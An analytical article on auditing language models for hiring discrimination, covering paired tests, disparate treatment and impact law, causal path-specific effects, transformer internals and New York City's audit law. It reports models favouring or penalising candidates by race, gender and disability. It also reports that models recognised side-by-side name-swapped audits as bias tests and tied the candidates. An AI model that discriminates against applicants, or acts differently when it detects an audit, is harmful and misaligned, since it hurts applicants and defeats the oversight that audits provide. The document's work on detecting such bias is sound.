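# Internal causal routes as evidence of discrimination by language models

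## What discrimination audits measure and what a causal route is

A discrimination audit tests whether a decision procedure treats people differently because of a protected attribute, such as race, sex, age or disability, on which the law forbids discrimination. Auditors developed the method to test human recruiters and have since applied it to large language models, the text-predicting programs that a growing number of employers use to screen résumés. In the standard design, called a paired test, the auditor submits two applications that are identical except for a demographic cue, usually the name, and compares the outcomes.

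Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran such a test on fourteen models, with 24,024 pairs of fictitious candidates for each. Every model received a real job posting and one candidate at a time, and had to answer "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview. In one pair shown to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, the two profiles list the same schooling, past jobs, age and gender, but one has a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. The model answers "yes" for one and "no" for the other. Its answers split this way in 3,643 pairs, about 15 percent of the total.

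Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, the numbers set in training that determine how the model turns text into an answer. A researcher can therefore trace which parts of the network carried the influence of the name to the output, by replacing intermediate values in the computation and running the model again. Is such a trace evidence of unlawful discrimination, and does it add anything to the fact that the two answers differed?

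An audit measures both how many decisions change with the name and the average gap between groups, and a model can score high on the first and low on the second. Most of Llama's split pairs cancelled out, leaving a net gap of 3.0 percentage points in favor of Black-coded names. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, had fewer splits, but they were more lopsided, with 953 pairs favoring the White-coded name and 443 the Black-coded one, a gap of 2.1 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap.

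A decision can also change for reasons other than race, and two White-coded names might also have produced different answers. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Before a Human Reads the Name* that a difference between two profiles can arise from the length of a name in the model's encoding, from the wording of the prompt, or from noise, since the same request sent twice can return different outputs. A name also conveys education, income and citizenship. In their experiment, they made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymous résumés, varying gender and ethnic group, and asked five models to estimate a salary. The average estimate was 1 to 3 percent higher for the male version in every combination of model and prompt. But the male and female versions also differed in descriptive wording ("decisive" against "empathetic"). When the researchers gave both versions the same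 wording, on 300 of the résumés, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in some models but not in others. Where they found an effect, it made up between a third and three fifths of the gap, so an auditor who attributed the whole gap to the name would have greatly overstated its effect.

### Two legal theories

The main U.S. statute on job discrimination, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, supports two kinds of claim. One is disparate treatment, which means treating a person worse because of a protected attribute. The statute forbids an employer to refuse to hire anyone "because of such individual's race, color, religion, sex, or national origin"; separate statutes cover age and disability. Title VII protects people of every race, so favoring Black-coded names can support a claim, as can favoring White-coded names.

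Disparate impact means unjustified harm to a protected group from a practice that is neutral on its face. The Supreme Court recognized the theory in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company had required a high school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test, requirements that fell more heavily on Black workers and bore no significant relation to performance on the job. A claim of this kind has three steps:

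1. The applicant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparity between groups.
2. The employer may answer with business necessity, by showing that the practice is job-related and needed.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative, a practice that would serve the employer as well with a smaller disparity and that the employer refuses to adopt.

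British and European Union law draw roughly the same line, between direct and indirect discrimination.

Under Title VII, business necessity is a defense to a claim of disparate impact but not to one of intentional discrimination, so it matters which theory applies. Suppose a model marks applicants down for their names. The employer could defend the model on the ground that it picks good workers only if the court treats the case as disparate impact rather than disparate treatment.

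One ruling in the leading American case on screening software has already depended on this distinction. Derek Mobley sued Workday after applying unsuccessfully for more than 150 jobs through its platform. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but let his disparate impact claim proceed (Manasturean, *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms*). In June 2026 the court again refused to dismiss discrimination claims against the company (Sellers 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*).

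On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* that disparate-impact liability is constitutional only where the disparity indicates a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. The opinion leaves the statute unchanged and private plaintiffs can still sue, as Zheliabovskii (2026) noted in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*.

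### One hiring graph

Both theories rest on causal words: "because of" in one, "causes" in the other. Researchers make such words precise with a causal graph, a diagram whose nodes are variables and whose arrows mean that a change in one variable would change the next. Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, use one for résumé screening. In simplified form it has two routes:

- protected attribute → education and work experience → score
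- protected attribute → name and address → score

Race affects education through, for example, the schools open to a child, and it affects the name because families in different groups tend to choose and inherit different names. Education and name are mediators, variables through which one variable affects another. The name is also a proxy, a feature that carries information about the protected attribute. Yu and colleagues label the route through education "business necessity" and the route through the name "redlining", after lenders' practice of refusing loans in minority neighborhoods. They treat only the route through education as permissible, but concede that the variables could be sorted differently.

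An invented example shows how the effect of race divides between the two routes. Suppose a model gives an applicant a score of 70. If the same person had belonged to another racial group, with the name and education that would have come with it, the score would have been 62. The difference of 8 points is the total effect of race, along all routes. If only the name changes to the one the person would have had, the score falls to 67. If only the education changes, it falls to 65. Three points of the effect therefore come through the name and five through education. The parts need not add up to the total, because a foreign-sounding name might count for more on a weak résumé than on a strong one, and the formulas for path-specific effects have to account for that.

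The computer scientist Judea Pearl worked out the underlying definitions, using sex discrimination in hiring as one example. In Pearl (2013), *Direct and Indirect Effects*, the direct effect of sex on hiring is the change that follows when sex changes and every mediator keeps its original value. The indirect effect is the change that follows when sex stays the same and every mediator takes the value it would have had under the other sex. Pearl took the definition of the direct effect from *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel* (1996), in which a federal appeals court framed the central question as whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race "and everything else had been the same."

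What counts as "everything else" depends on which mediators the graph includes, and this choice matters a good deal for language models. A human interviewer sees the applicant, so an arrow can run straight from sex or race to the decision. A model that receives only text has no such arrow unless the résumé states the attribute, so any influence of race must pass through something on the page, such as the name. The name's influence is an indirect effect if the name has its own node in the graph, but the same influence counts as direct if qualifications are the only mediators. For the same reason, a "direct effect" in Pearl's sense is different from "direct discrimination" in British law.

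A paired test measures only the graph's arrow from name to score, because the auditor sets the name and holds education fixed. A comparison of selection rates among real applicants mixes this direct route with the route through education, and with any other differences between the people who applied. Yu and colleagues built a collection of about 60,800 synthetic résumés to separate the two routes. They drew the profiles from US population statistics, so that names, addresses, education and experience vary together roughly as they do among actual workers, and an auditor can estimate how much of a disparity each route accounts for.

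### Inside the model

So far the arrow from name to score has been a single step, but inside a language model it represents a long computation. Nearly all current models are transformers, a type of neural network, and tracing routes through them requires understanding only a few of their parts.

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common first name may be one token and a rarer one several, so two texts that differ only in the name can have different numbers of tokens. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. Researchers call these lists the residual stream. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon, a language model with 32 layers and a list of 4,096 numbers for each token.

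A layer does two things. Its attention heads, of which there are usually many side by side, move information from one position to another. A second block, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, then transforms the information at each position separately. Both add their results to the stream and erase nothing outright. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the rule for a layer in a form that comes to this:

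stream after the layer = stream before it + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP

The final state is therefore a sum to which every head and every MLP contributes a term (leaving aside a rescaling step), so it makes sense to ask how much any one of them contributed. The numbers the network computes along the way for a particular input are called activations. They differ from résumé to résumé, while the weights stay the same.

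At the end, the model converts the stream at the last position into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary, and uses them to choose the next token. Gao and colleagues closed every prompt with a request for one word, yes or no, and had the model always choose the highest-scoring token, so the decision was in effect a comparison of two logits. In a made-up example, a name could shrink the lead of "yes" over "no" from 2.0 to 0.4 without changing the answer. An auditor who only counted answers would miss that shift, but could see it in the logits without knowing how the earlier layers produced it.

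In the transformers discussed here, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so only the last position has access to the whole prompt. The name sits somewhere in the middle. For the name to affect the answer, attention heads must carry information from its positions to the last one, in one or more steps. An internal route is a chain of components through which a change in the input alters the output in this way.

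*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple, well-understood case in which a small model completes a surname that appeared earlier in the text. The text mentions a Mr Dursley, whose name the model splits into "D", "urs" and "ley", and later breaks off after a second "Mr D". One attention head stores, at the position of "urs", the information that the previous token was "D". A second head, at the end of the text, uses that information to raise the logit of "urs". The two heads and the connection between them form a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that accounts for a behavior.

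### The social graph and the computational graph

The word "route" has now appeared in two senses that are easy to confuse. The hiring graph is a social graph. Its nodes are facts about people, such as race, schooling and name, and its arrows stand for processes in the world, such as how families name children and who gets into which college. The diagram of heads and MLPs is a computational graph, in which the nodes are components of a program and the arrows are numbers passed between them.

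The computational graph describes only what happens within the arrows of the social graph that end at the score. Tracing activations can show how the model handles a name or a degree in its input, but not why the applicant has that degree, because the arrow from race to education lies outside the model. The name and the degree also go through the same layers, and may go through the same heads, so routes that are separate in the social graph may not stay separate inside the model.

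The social graph is a hypothesis about society that researchers can never be certain of, because nobody can give a person another race at birth and observe how their schooling changes. Pearl noted that measuring natural direct effects would require testing the same people under both conditions, which is rarely possible. Researchers can do this routinely with a model by running the same résumé again with only one activation changed. However, the nodes of the computational graph are harder to interpret. Employers, judges and statisticians all understand "education", even if they would disagree about exactly what it covers, but "head 7 in layer 12" has no meaning until someone works out what it does.

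Researchers have not even settled what the nodes of a causal graph should be. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) argues that networks do not divide naturally into their architectural parts, such as attention heads. Many researchers instead use features, which are patterns in the activations that correspond to a concept. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses a feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in pictures. When researchers forced this feature far above its normal level, the model described itself as the bridge. A graph of features has more readable labels than a graph of heads, but the labels are the researchers' interpretation. An auditor who shows that the influence of a name passed through a component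 still needs an argument connecting that component to a category in the social graph before concluding that race affected the score by an impermissible route.

People who work on these questions disagree about how much of the causal route an audit needs to trace. Some hold that outputs are enough, because if changing a name changes the decision, the steps in between don't matter. Researchers in path-specific fairness want to know how much of a disparity runs through qualifications and how much through proxies before they call it discrimination. Others would look for the routes inside the network, where they can intervene on every component. Skeptics doubt that the components correspond to legal categories, or that two auditors of the same model would report the same route. Lawyers also disagree about whether a plaintiff needs to prove a mechanism at all and whether a court would admit the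 evidence.

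## The case for judging a model by its outputs

The simplest position is that an auditor should test a model's decisions and ignore its internals. Rejection harms applicants, and a behavioral test, which uses only inputs and outputs, measures rejections directly. Activations are at most evidence of how the harm came about, and encoding an applicant's race does no harm if the model does not use it. A behavioral test also needs no theory of the network, so the auditor can report that the answer changed when the applicant's name changed without first deciding whether to describe the model in terms of attention heads or features.

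Outputs are also easier to test, because anyone who can send a model a résumé can run a paired test. Tracing an internal route requires the model's weights, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep private for their leading models. Courts are familiar with evidence about outcomes. *Griggs* depended on who met the company's requirements, and civil rights groups have long sent out testers, people who inquire about a home or a job only to find out whether the landlord or employer discriminates. In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a tester who got false information about vacancies could sue under the Fair Housing Act.

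### Why a model may be easier to sue over than a manager

Kim and Eisler (2026) argue in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* that algorithms make discrimination easier to prove. Legal scholars have mostly expected the opposite, because nobody can follow a model's reasoning. Kim and Eisler point out that nobody can follow a hiring manager's reasoning either, which is why disparate impact law has been based on results from the start. In their view, a model is easier to challenge than a manager because it is consistent, replicable and "flat".

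Gaps between groups are easier to interpret when a model makes the decisions, because a model is more consistent than a manager. A manager may judge the same résumé differently in the morning and the evening, or after a run of strong candidates, so a gap could reflect many unrelated decisions. A model applies the same weights every time. Chatbots add some randomness, but they sample from a fixed distribution, so their selection rates stay stable over thousands of applicants.

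Replicability helps plaintiffs meet the requirement to identify a particular employment practice. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), a class action covering 1.5 million workers failed because thousands of managers had each used their own discretion, which the Supreme Court did not accept as a common practice. A model is a single practice, and in 2025 the court hearing the Workday case called the company's recommendation system a "unified policy" when it let the case go forward as a nationwide collective action. An expert can also remove a feature from a model, or retrain it, and measure how much the disparity shrinks, which gives the plaintiff a concrete less discriminatory alternative. Nobody can rerun a manager's past hiring decisions in this way.

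Kim and Eisler use "flatness" to mean that a model, however many parameters it has, is a single procedure, without the mix of stated criteria, implicit bias and office culture that goes into a human decision. So the plaintiff has no competing motives to disentangle. Kim and Eisler conclude that opacity doesn't matter to the plaintiff's opening case but burdens the employer, who must then show that a model its own engineers cannot explain is job-related.

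That last step is the weakest. An employer can defend a written test by showing that scores predict job performance, without explaining how the test works. It could try the same defense for a model, since it may rely on outputs alone if the plaintiff may. Consistency also holds only for one version of a model with one prompt. Gao and colleagues found a gap against Black-coded names in GPT-3.5-turbo and none in GPT-5.4-mini, so an expert who reruns a vendor's current model may not be testing the model that rejected the plaintiff.

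### Comparing selection rates

The standard statistical proof can be done by hand. Suppose a model screens 1,000 White and 1,000 Black applicants and selects 300 of the White applicants and 210 of the Black ones. The selection rates are 30 and 21 percent, a ratio of 0.70. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, has long used a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, which treats a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of a disparate impact. To reach 0.80, the model would have had to select 240 Black applicants.

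The ratio takes no account of chance, so experts also calculate how large the gap is compared with the gaps that random variation would produce. The overall selection rate here is 510 out of 2,000, or 0.255, which gives

z = (0.30 − 0.21) / √(0.255 × 0.745 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) ≈ 4.6

The gap is 4.6 standard deviations from zero. If race had no connection with selection, a gap this wide in either direction would occur about four times in a million. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a case about jury selection, the Supreme Court suggested that a difference of more than two or three standard deviations casts doubt on chance as the explanation.

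An auditor needs both the ratio and z. If 30 of 100 White and 21 of 100 Black applicants were selected, the ratio would still be 0.70, but z would be 1.5, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven. With 100,000 applicants in each group and selection rates of 30 and 29 percent, z would be 4.9 even though the ratio was 0.97. A large employer can therefore have a disparity that is highly statistically significant but too small to fail the four-fifths rule.

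Neither number shows what caused the gap. If the Black applicants in this pool had less work experience on average, a model that ignored names could still have selected 300 and 210. Measuring how much of the gap comes from experience and how much from names requires the path-specific methods that Yu and colleagues use.

### What a paired test isolates

A paired test removes that ambiguity for one cue at a time because it holds experience fixed. Pairs in which both applications succeed or both fail don't show which name the model favors, so the analysis uses only the split pairs, in which one succeeds and the other fails. Gao and colleagues found 1,396 split pairs for GPT-3.5-turbo. If the name made no difference, about 698 of them would favor the White-coded name, with a standard deviation of about 19 if the pairs are independent. The actual number was 953, more than 13 standard deviations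 higher.

The paired test is precise, but it misses some kinds of discrimination. Duke Power's diploma requirement would have passed one, since two applicants with the same schooling and different names would have gotten the same answer. A selection-rate comparison detects a rule like that. An auditor who wants to cover both disparate impact and disparate treatment therefore needs both tests, and neither requires access to the model's internals.

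### An experiment with stated attributes

Outputs can show more than whether two answers differ. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) tested 29 models on 177 occupations that cover nearly half of U.S. employment. For each occupation, they generated 100 candidates from government data on the skills, schooling and experience that the work requires. A block of text near the top of each nameless résumé stated the candidate's gender, race (Black or White) and whether the candidate reported a disability, so every résumé existed in eight versions. Each model made 70,800 choices between two different candidates, shown in random order, and had to answer "1" or "2" each time.

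Since the two candidates differed in qualifications as well as demographics, the researchers used a regression to separate the influences. In outline:

log odds of choosing candidate A over B = β × (differences in gender, race and disability) + δ × (differences in qualifications) + λ × (difference in order)

Each β measures how much a demographic attribute adds to a candidate's chances when qualifications and order are equal. Real applicants have strengths that no dataset records, which can bias estimates if they are unevenly spread between groups. The researchers ruled out this bias by setting every qualification themselves and assigning the attributes independently.

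Twenty of the models were instruction-tuned, meaning developers had trained them further to follow instructions and conform to human preferences. These models chose women 13 percent more often than otherwise identical men (β = +0.119), or about 53 times in 100. They chose Black candidates 8 percent more often than White ones (β = +0.079), and disabled candidates 6 percent less often than others (β = −0.066). All twenty favored women and all but two favored Black candidates, but some favored disabled candidates while others favored candidates without disabilities.

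Wang and colleagues compare the advantage for women to about one additional year of education. In the same regression, that advantage is equivalent to less than three months of work experience. If these figures were selection rates, the rate for men would be 0.89 times the rate for women, and the rate for White candidates would be 0.92 times the rate for Black candidates, so both ratios would pass the four-fifths rule.

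Human employers behave differently. In a meta-analysis of 169 experiments with fictitious applications, Black candidates got 32 percent fewer positive responses than equally qualified White candidates. Disabled candidates got 41 percent fewer than candidates without disabilities, and women got 4 percent more than men. The comparison between employers and models is imperfect for race, because experiments on employers usually signal race through a name, while the models' prompts state it explicitly.

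The study also compared ten instruction-tuned models with their base versions, which had learned only to predict text. Tuning increased the advantage of women by 396 percent, that of Black candidates by 413 percent, and the disability penalty by 152 percent. But the base models hardly responded to anything on the résumé, and tuning also increased the weight of every qualification, by 235 to 352 percent. In equivalent years of schooling, the advantage for women barely changed, from 1.2 to 1.3, and the disability penalty shrank from 1.6 to 0.9. Much of the increase therefore came from the tuned models responding more strongly to the résumé as a whole.

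Wang and colleagues varied the inputs, recorded the answers, and found that the models rewarded the same qualifications differently by group. For a White man without a disability, one standard deviation of additional general skill raised the log odds of selection by 0.19. For an otherwise identical woman, it raised them by 0.32. Skill also counted for more for Black and disabled candidates, and experience counted for more for women and Black candidates but not for disabled candidates. When a résumé listed no work history, and so gave no evidence of skills either, tuned models penalized all three groups more than the base versions did. Economists call this kind of pattern statistical discrimination, in which an evaluator fills gaps in the evidence with assumptions about the group.

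They then examined the internal activations of Olmo-3-32B, a model with public weights and training data. They took two White, male, non-disabled candidates, changed one attribute of the first, and measured how the residual stream at the last position shifted in each layer. They counted only the part of the shift that pointed from the answer "2" toward the answer "1". On this measure, the tuned model and its base version were almost the same in the early layers. By the final layer, tuning had changed the measure by +0.440 for race, +0.267 for gender and −0.083 for disability.

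This measure adds little to the behavioral result. At the final layer it is close to the difference between the two logits that determine the answer, so it expresses the same preference in other units. In earlier layers it roughly shows where the preference builds up, but it would miss any influence stored in another direction. The researchers read the activations without altering them, so the analysis cannot establish that any particular layer or component produced the effect. Averaged over all layers, the shift for disability was slightly positive, although lower than the other two.

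### An experiment with names

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, got a much less striking result from 40,726 requests to five newer models, among them GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They wanted to check a finding from research on charitable aid, where models had favored minority applicants when rating applicants one at a time but penalized some of them when ranking applicants side by side. They used applications for jobs, loans and emergency care, with twelve profiles in each domain and forty names as the only demographic cue. The models had to give a score from 1 to 5, a yes-or-no decision, or a ranking of four applications with ties allowed.

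The plan called for 36 comparisons between groups. Chance alone would make about two of them look significant by the usual standard, so the researchers applied a stricter one, and none met it. In hiring, applicants with Black-coded names scored 0.047 points higher on the five-point scale, with a 95 percent interval from 0.002 to 0.092. Wang and colleagues found a difference in the same direction, but this one did not meet the stricter standard.

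A null result is informative only to the extent that the test could have detected an effect. When the researchers added an artificial disparity of half a rank position to the triage data, their method estimated it at 0.48 positions, but it could not reliably detect added disparities of a tenth of a position or less. With 12,000 more ranked applications, they could rule out a hiring penalty for Black-coded names of more than 0.052 positions, which is smaller than the largest ranking penalty in the charity research. They could not rule out a penalty of that size in lending or triage.

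They also asked the models, in a separate session, what each request had been for. When four applications were identical except for names that signaled different races, the models described the request as a fairness or bias test 89 percent of the time and always ranked the four candidates equally. The models did both just as often when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighborhood, so the ties may reflect identical qualifications. They described the request as a fairness or bias test only 2 percent of the time when the qualifications varied as well, and never when applications were shown singly. An auditor who puts near-identical résumés side by side will therefore learn almost nothing. Paired tests that show one application at a time, like that of Gao and colleagues, are harder for models to recognize.

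The order of the candidates mattered about as much as their names. The candidate listed first gained 0.11 rank positions, or 0.09 standard deviations. The largest demographic effect was 0.05 standard deviations, though the difference between the two was within the margin of error. Kim and Eisler list the order of review among the things that make human judgment unreliable, and it evidently affects models too. Wang and colleagues found no significant effect of order, but they pooled twenty models, so opposite effects in different models could have cancelled out.

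Vohra and Ravikiran report a mistake of their own that shows why a paired test is only reliable if the pairs match. In a side test with reworded instructions, Black-coded names appeared to lower ratings by 0.32 points, but the schedule for assigning names had put them on weaker applications. When the researchers compared names on the same applications, the effect fell to 0.01 points.

### How far the two studies conflict

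| | Wang and colleagues | Vohra and Ravikiran |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic cue | Race, gender and disability stated outright | Name only |
| Task | Choose one of two candidates | Score one, accept or reject one, or rank four |
| Ties | Impossible | Allowed in rankings |
| Models | 20 instruction-tuned and 9 base models | 5 newer models |
| Scale | 1.4 million choices by the tuned models | 40,726 requests in three domains |
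| Black candidates compared with White, in hiring | Chosen 8 percent more often | 0.047 points higher in scores; no detectable difference in decisions or rankings |

Both studies suggest at most a small advantage for Black candidates in hiring, and neither found a penalty. The sizes of their estimates are harder to reconcile. A change of 0.079 in log odds would raise a 56 percent chance of making the shortlist by about two percentage points. Vohra and Ravikiran, whose models shortlisted 56 percent of applications, estimated the gap between Black and White applicants at −0.2 points, with an interval from −0.5 to +0.2. This comparison is rough because a name can change the decision only on borderline applications, and their twelve hiring profiles may have included few of these.

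The difference in cue probably explains part of the discrepancy. A name signals race less clearly than a statement that the candidate is Black. Vohra and Ravikiran cite earlier research in which models responded more favorably to an explicit demographic label than to the same information conveyed indirectly. The format probably matters too. A model that leans very slightly toward one candidate must still pick that candidate when it has to answer "1" or "2", but it can declare a tie when the instructions allow one. Neither study tested names and stated attributes on the same résumés and models, which would be necessary to separate these explanations.

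That experiment would be a behavioral test, so the disagreement is no reason to abandon outputs as evidence, but it does limit what any one result can prove. Real résumés seldom state an applicant's race, so an employer could fairly object that the advantages Wang and colleagues measured might not arise in its own hiring. A plaintiff could also fairly object that finding no discrimination with five models and twelve résumés doesn't show that a different system is free of it. The most persuasive test would use the employer's own model, prompt and applicants, but outsiders rarely have access to them.

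### New York City's audit law

Kim and Eisler blame this lack of information for the shortage of successful lawsuits. Applicants often do not know that software screened them, and they see only their own result, not the rates for each group. Kim and Eisler propose letting testers with synthetic profiles sue over algorithms, making employers report outcomes by group, and giving regulators a right to see aggregate results.

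New York City already requires something close to the second of these. Local Law 144 prohibits employers from using an automated employment decision tool unless they have had it audited for bias and notified candidates. An independent auditor must test the tool every year, and the employer must post a summary of the results, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law on July 5, 2023, and the penalty is up to $1,500 per violation per day.

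As in the example above, the auditor must divide the selection or scoring rate for each sex, race and ethnic group by the rate of the highest group, so the invented employer would have to publish a ratio of 0.70. The law sets no minimum ratio and does not require a paired test. *Null Compliance* (2024) uses the term "disparate impact audit" instead of the law's "bias audit", because the calculation covers only that kind of discrimination and only race and gender. The calculation would not detect the disability penalty that Wang and colleagues found.

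The law also applies only if the tool replaces human discretion or substantially assists it, for instance by counting for more than any other criterion, and employers have considerable freedom to decide that theirs does not. Few have published audits. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected all the audits they could find up to November 2024, which covered about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a search of 267 employers that found 14 audit reports. Most of the audited tools met the EEOC's threshold, but the researchers suspected that employers were withholding bad results because publishing them could invite a lawsuit and might be riskier than ignoring the law. If so, the published ratios do not reliably represent the tools in use.

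Enforcement has done little to change that calculation. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's first two years of enforcement and called it ineffective. DLA Piper reports that three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same set. Timko and Schmidt, who write for a consulting firm that sells help with these audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to set up a process for finding violators without a complaint, or to study why so few people complain.

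The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, as well as more money, more staff and a research division. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm's November alert to clients, lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October that Levine's AI strategy emphasizes enforcing existing laws. New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) also orders a study of how automated employment decision tools affect employees.

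## The case for separating permissible from impermissible routes

New York City makes employers publish a ratio that compares the rates at which a hiring model selects different groups. Two models can have the same ratio even if one rewards long work histories and the other rewards White-coded names. Researchers in path-specific fairness want audits to distinguish between these models. They hold that a disparity may be justified if it arises through real qualifications, but not if it arises through a name or an address.

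The standard example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. In 1973 the university admitted about 44 percent of the men who applied and 35 percent of the women. But women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants, and within departments they did slightly better than men. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, call the choice of department a resolving variable, a variable that the protected attribute influences in a way people accept as non-discriminatory.

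*A causal framework for discovering and removing direct and indirect discrimination* (Zhang, Wu and Wu, 2016) measured direct discrimination along the arrow from the protected attribute to the decision, and indirect discrimination along every route that contains a "redlining" attribute. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner and colleagues, 2017) proposed a stricter test, in which a decision is fair to someone if it would have been the same had that person's protected attribute been different. This test counts the attribute's whole effect, so it would treat the effect of the women's choice of department as unfairness by Berkeley, though a supplement to the paper offers a variant that exempts chosen routes. *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2017) defined discrimination as an effect along disallowed routes. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa and Gillam, 2018) then defined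 a decision as fair to an individual if it would have been the same had the attribute been different along the unfair routes only.

### Why a comparison of rates can mislead

Nabi and Shpitser give an invented example from a state that bars employers from considering past convictions. In their data, 99 percent of the men have a conviction and 1 percent of the women do. The employer hires at these rates:

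| | With a conviction | Without a conviction |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 6% | 20% |
| Women | 1% | 5% |

A conviction reduces a man's chance of a job by 70 percent and a woman's by 80 percent. But overall, the employer hires 6.0 percent of the people with convictions, who are nearly all men, and 5.2 percent of the people without, who are nearly all women. An auditor who compared these two rates would conclude that a conviction does no harm.

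Kilbertus and colleagues proved more generally that no criterion based only on the joint statistics of attributes, features, outcomes and predictions can reliably show whether an attribute influences a prediction by an unjustified route. Two different causal graphs can produce exactly the same data. The auditor therefore has to assume a graph or intervene, and a paired test intervenes only on the name.

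### Formulas for the parts

To divide a disparity, let S(g, q, p) be the share of applicants a model would select if they belonged to group g, had the qualifications they would have had in group q, and had the names and addresses they would have had in group p. With B for Black and W for White, S(B, B, B) is the selection rate for Black applicants as they are. The four effects are then:

- total effect = S(W, W, W) − S(B, B, B)
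- natural direct effect = S(W, B, B) − S(B, B, B)
- natural indirect effect = S(B, W, W) − S(B, B, B)
- path-specific effect through qualifications = S(B, W, B) − S(B, B, B)

The total effect measures how the outcome changes when race and everything that depends on it change, the direct effect when race alone changes, and the indirect effect when only the mediators change. The direct and indirect effects are "natural" when the mediators take the values each person would have had, instead of one level that the auditor sets for everybody. Pearl explains these two effects as answers to policy questions, such as questions about hiring. For men, the direct effect is how much their hiring would change if employers treated their applications as though women had sent them, and the indirect effect is how much it would change if men acquired the same qualifications as women.

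*Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) works through a small hiring example in which men have a 9 in 12 chance of getting a job. Women would have an 8 in 12 chance if they had the education and hobbies they would have had as men, so the direct effect of being a woman is −1/12. The survey treats education as a fair influence and hobbies as an unfair one. The indirect effect combines the two, so an auditor also needs path-specific effects, which can isolate one route by changing only the qualifications.

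Pearl's direct and indirect effects do not generally add up to the total effect. In his formula, the total equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the opposite change, from White to Black. Later researchers mostly prefer parts that add up, so they measure the indirect effect after race has changed, as S(W, W, W) − S(W, B, B). Both versions are legitimate, but they differ whenever the model gives a qualification more weight for one group than for another, as Wang and colleagues found that tuned models do.

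### How the order changes the answer

Return to the invented model that selects 30 percent of White and 21 percent of Black applicants. Suppose that the two pools differ only in qualifications, names and addresses, and that the model sees nothing else about race, so the direct effect is zero. The auditor can then fill in the two mixed cases:

| | Names and addresses as for Black applicants | Names and addresses as for White applicants |
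|---|---|---|
| Qualifications as for Black applicants | 21% | 23% |
| Qualifications as for White applicants | 26% | 30% |

If an auditor changes the qualifications first, the qualifications effect is 5 points (21 to 26) and the proxy effect is 4 (26 to 30). Changing the proxies first instead gives a proxy effect of 2 points (21 to 23) and a qualifications effect of 7 (23 to 30). The results differ because the model gives more credit for qualifications when they come with a White-coded name, and the data don't determine which route those 2 extra points belong to. Yu and colleagues average the two orders, which gives 6 points for qualifications and 3 for proxies, adding up to the gap of 9. Averaging is a convention that treats the two routes evenly, and a plaintiff could argue for a proxy effect of 4 points while the employer argued for 2.

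The choice could determine whether the model passes the four-fifths rule once the proxies' effect is removed. If every applicant had the names and addresses typical of White applicants, the selection rates would be 30 and 23 percent, a ratio of 0.77, which fails. With those typical of Black applicants, the rates would be 26 and 21 percent, a ratio of 0.81, which passes. The same problem arises among the components of a network, where there are many more routes to put in order.

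### When data cannot separate two routes

Some divisions are impossible even with unlimited data. Pearl left open the question of when this happens, and Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, answered it. Suppose that education raises an applicant's score, and also helps to determine where the applicant can afford to live, which affects the score too. The auditor accepts the first route and rejects the second:

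- race → education → score
- race → education → address → score

To isolate the first route for a Black applicant, the auditor must compute the score using the education this person would have had if White, but set the address using the education the person actually had. No experiment can show how these two educations are related, because nobody ever has both. Researchers call a variable a recanting witness when, like education here, it must take one value on one route and a different value on the other.

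Avin and colleagues showed that, in a graph without hidden common causes, data can identify the effect along a chosen set of routes except when a variable on a chosen route also leads to the outcome by a route that the auditor has excluded. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) states this restriction as a requirement that each arrow leaving the protected attribute carry a single value. An auditor can therefore count all the effects of race that pass through education as permissible, or none of them, but cannot permit some and exclude others.

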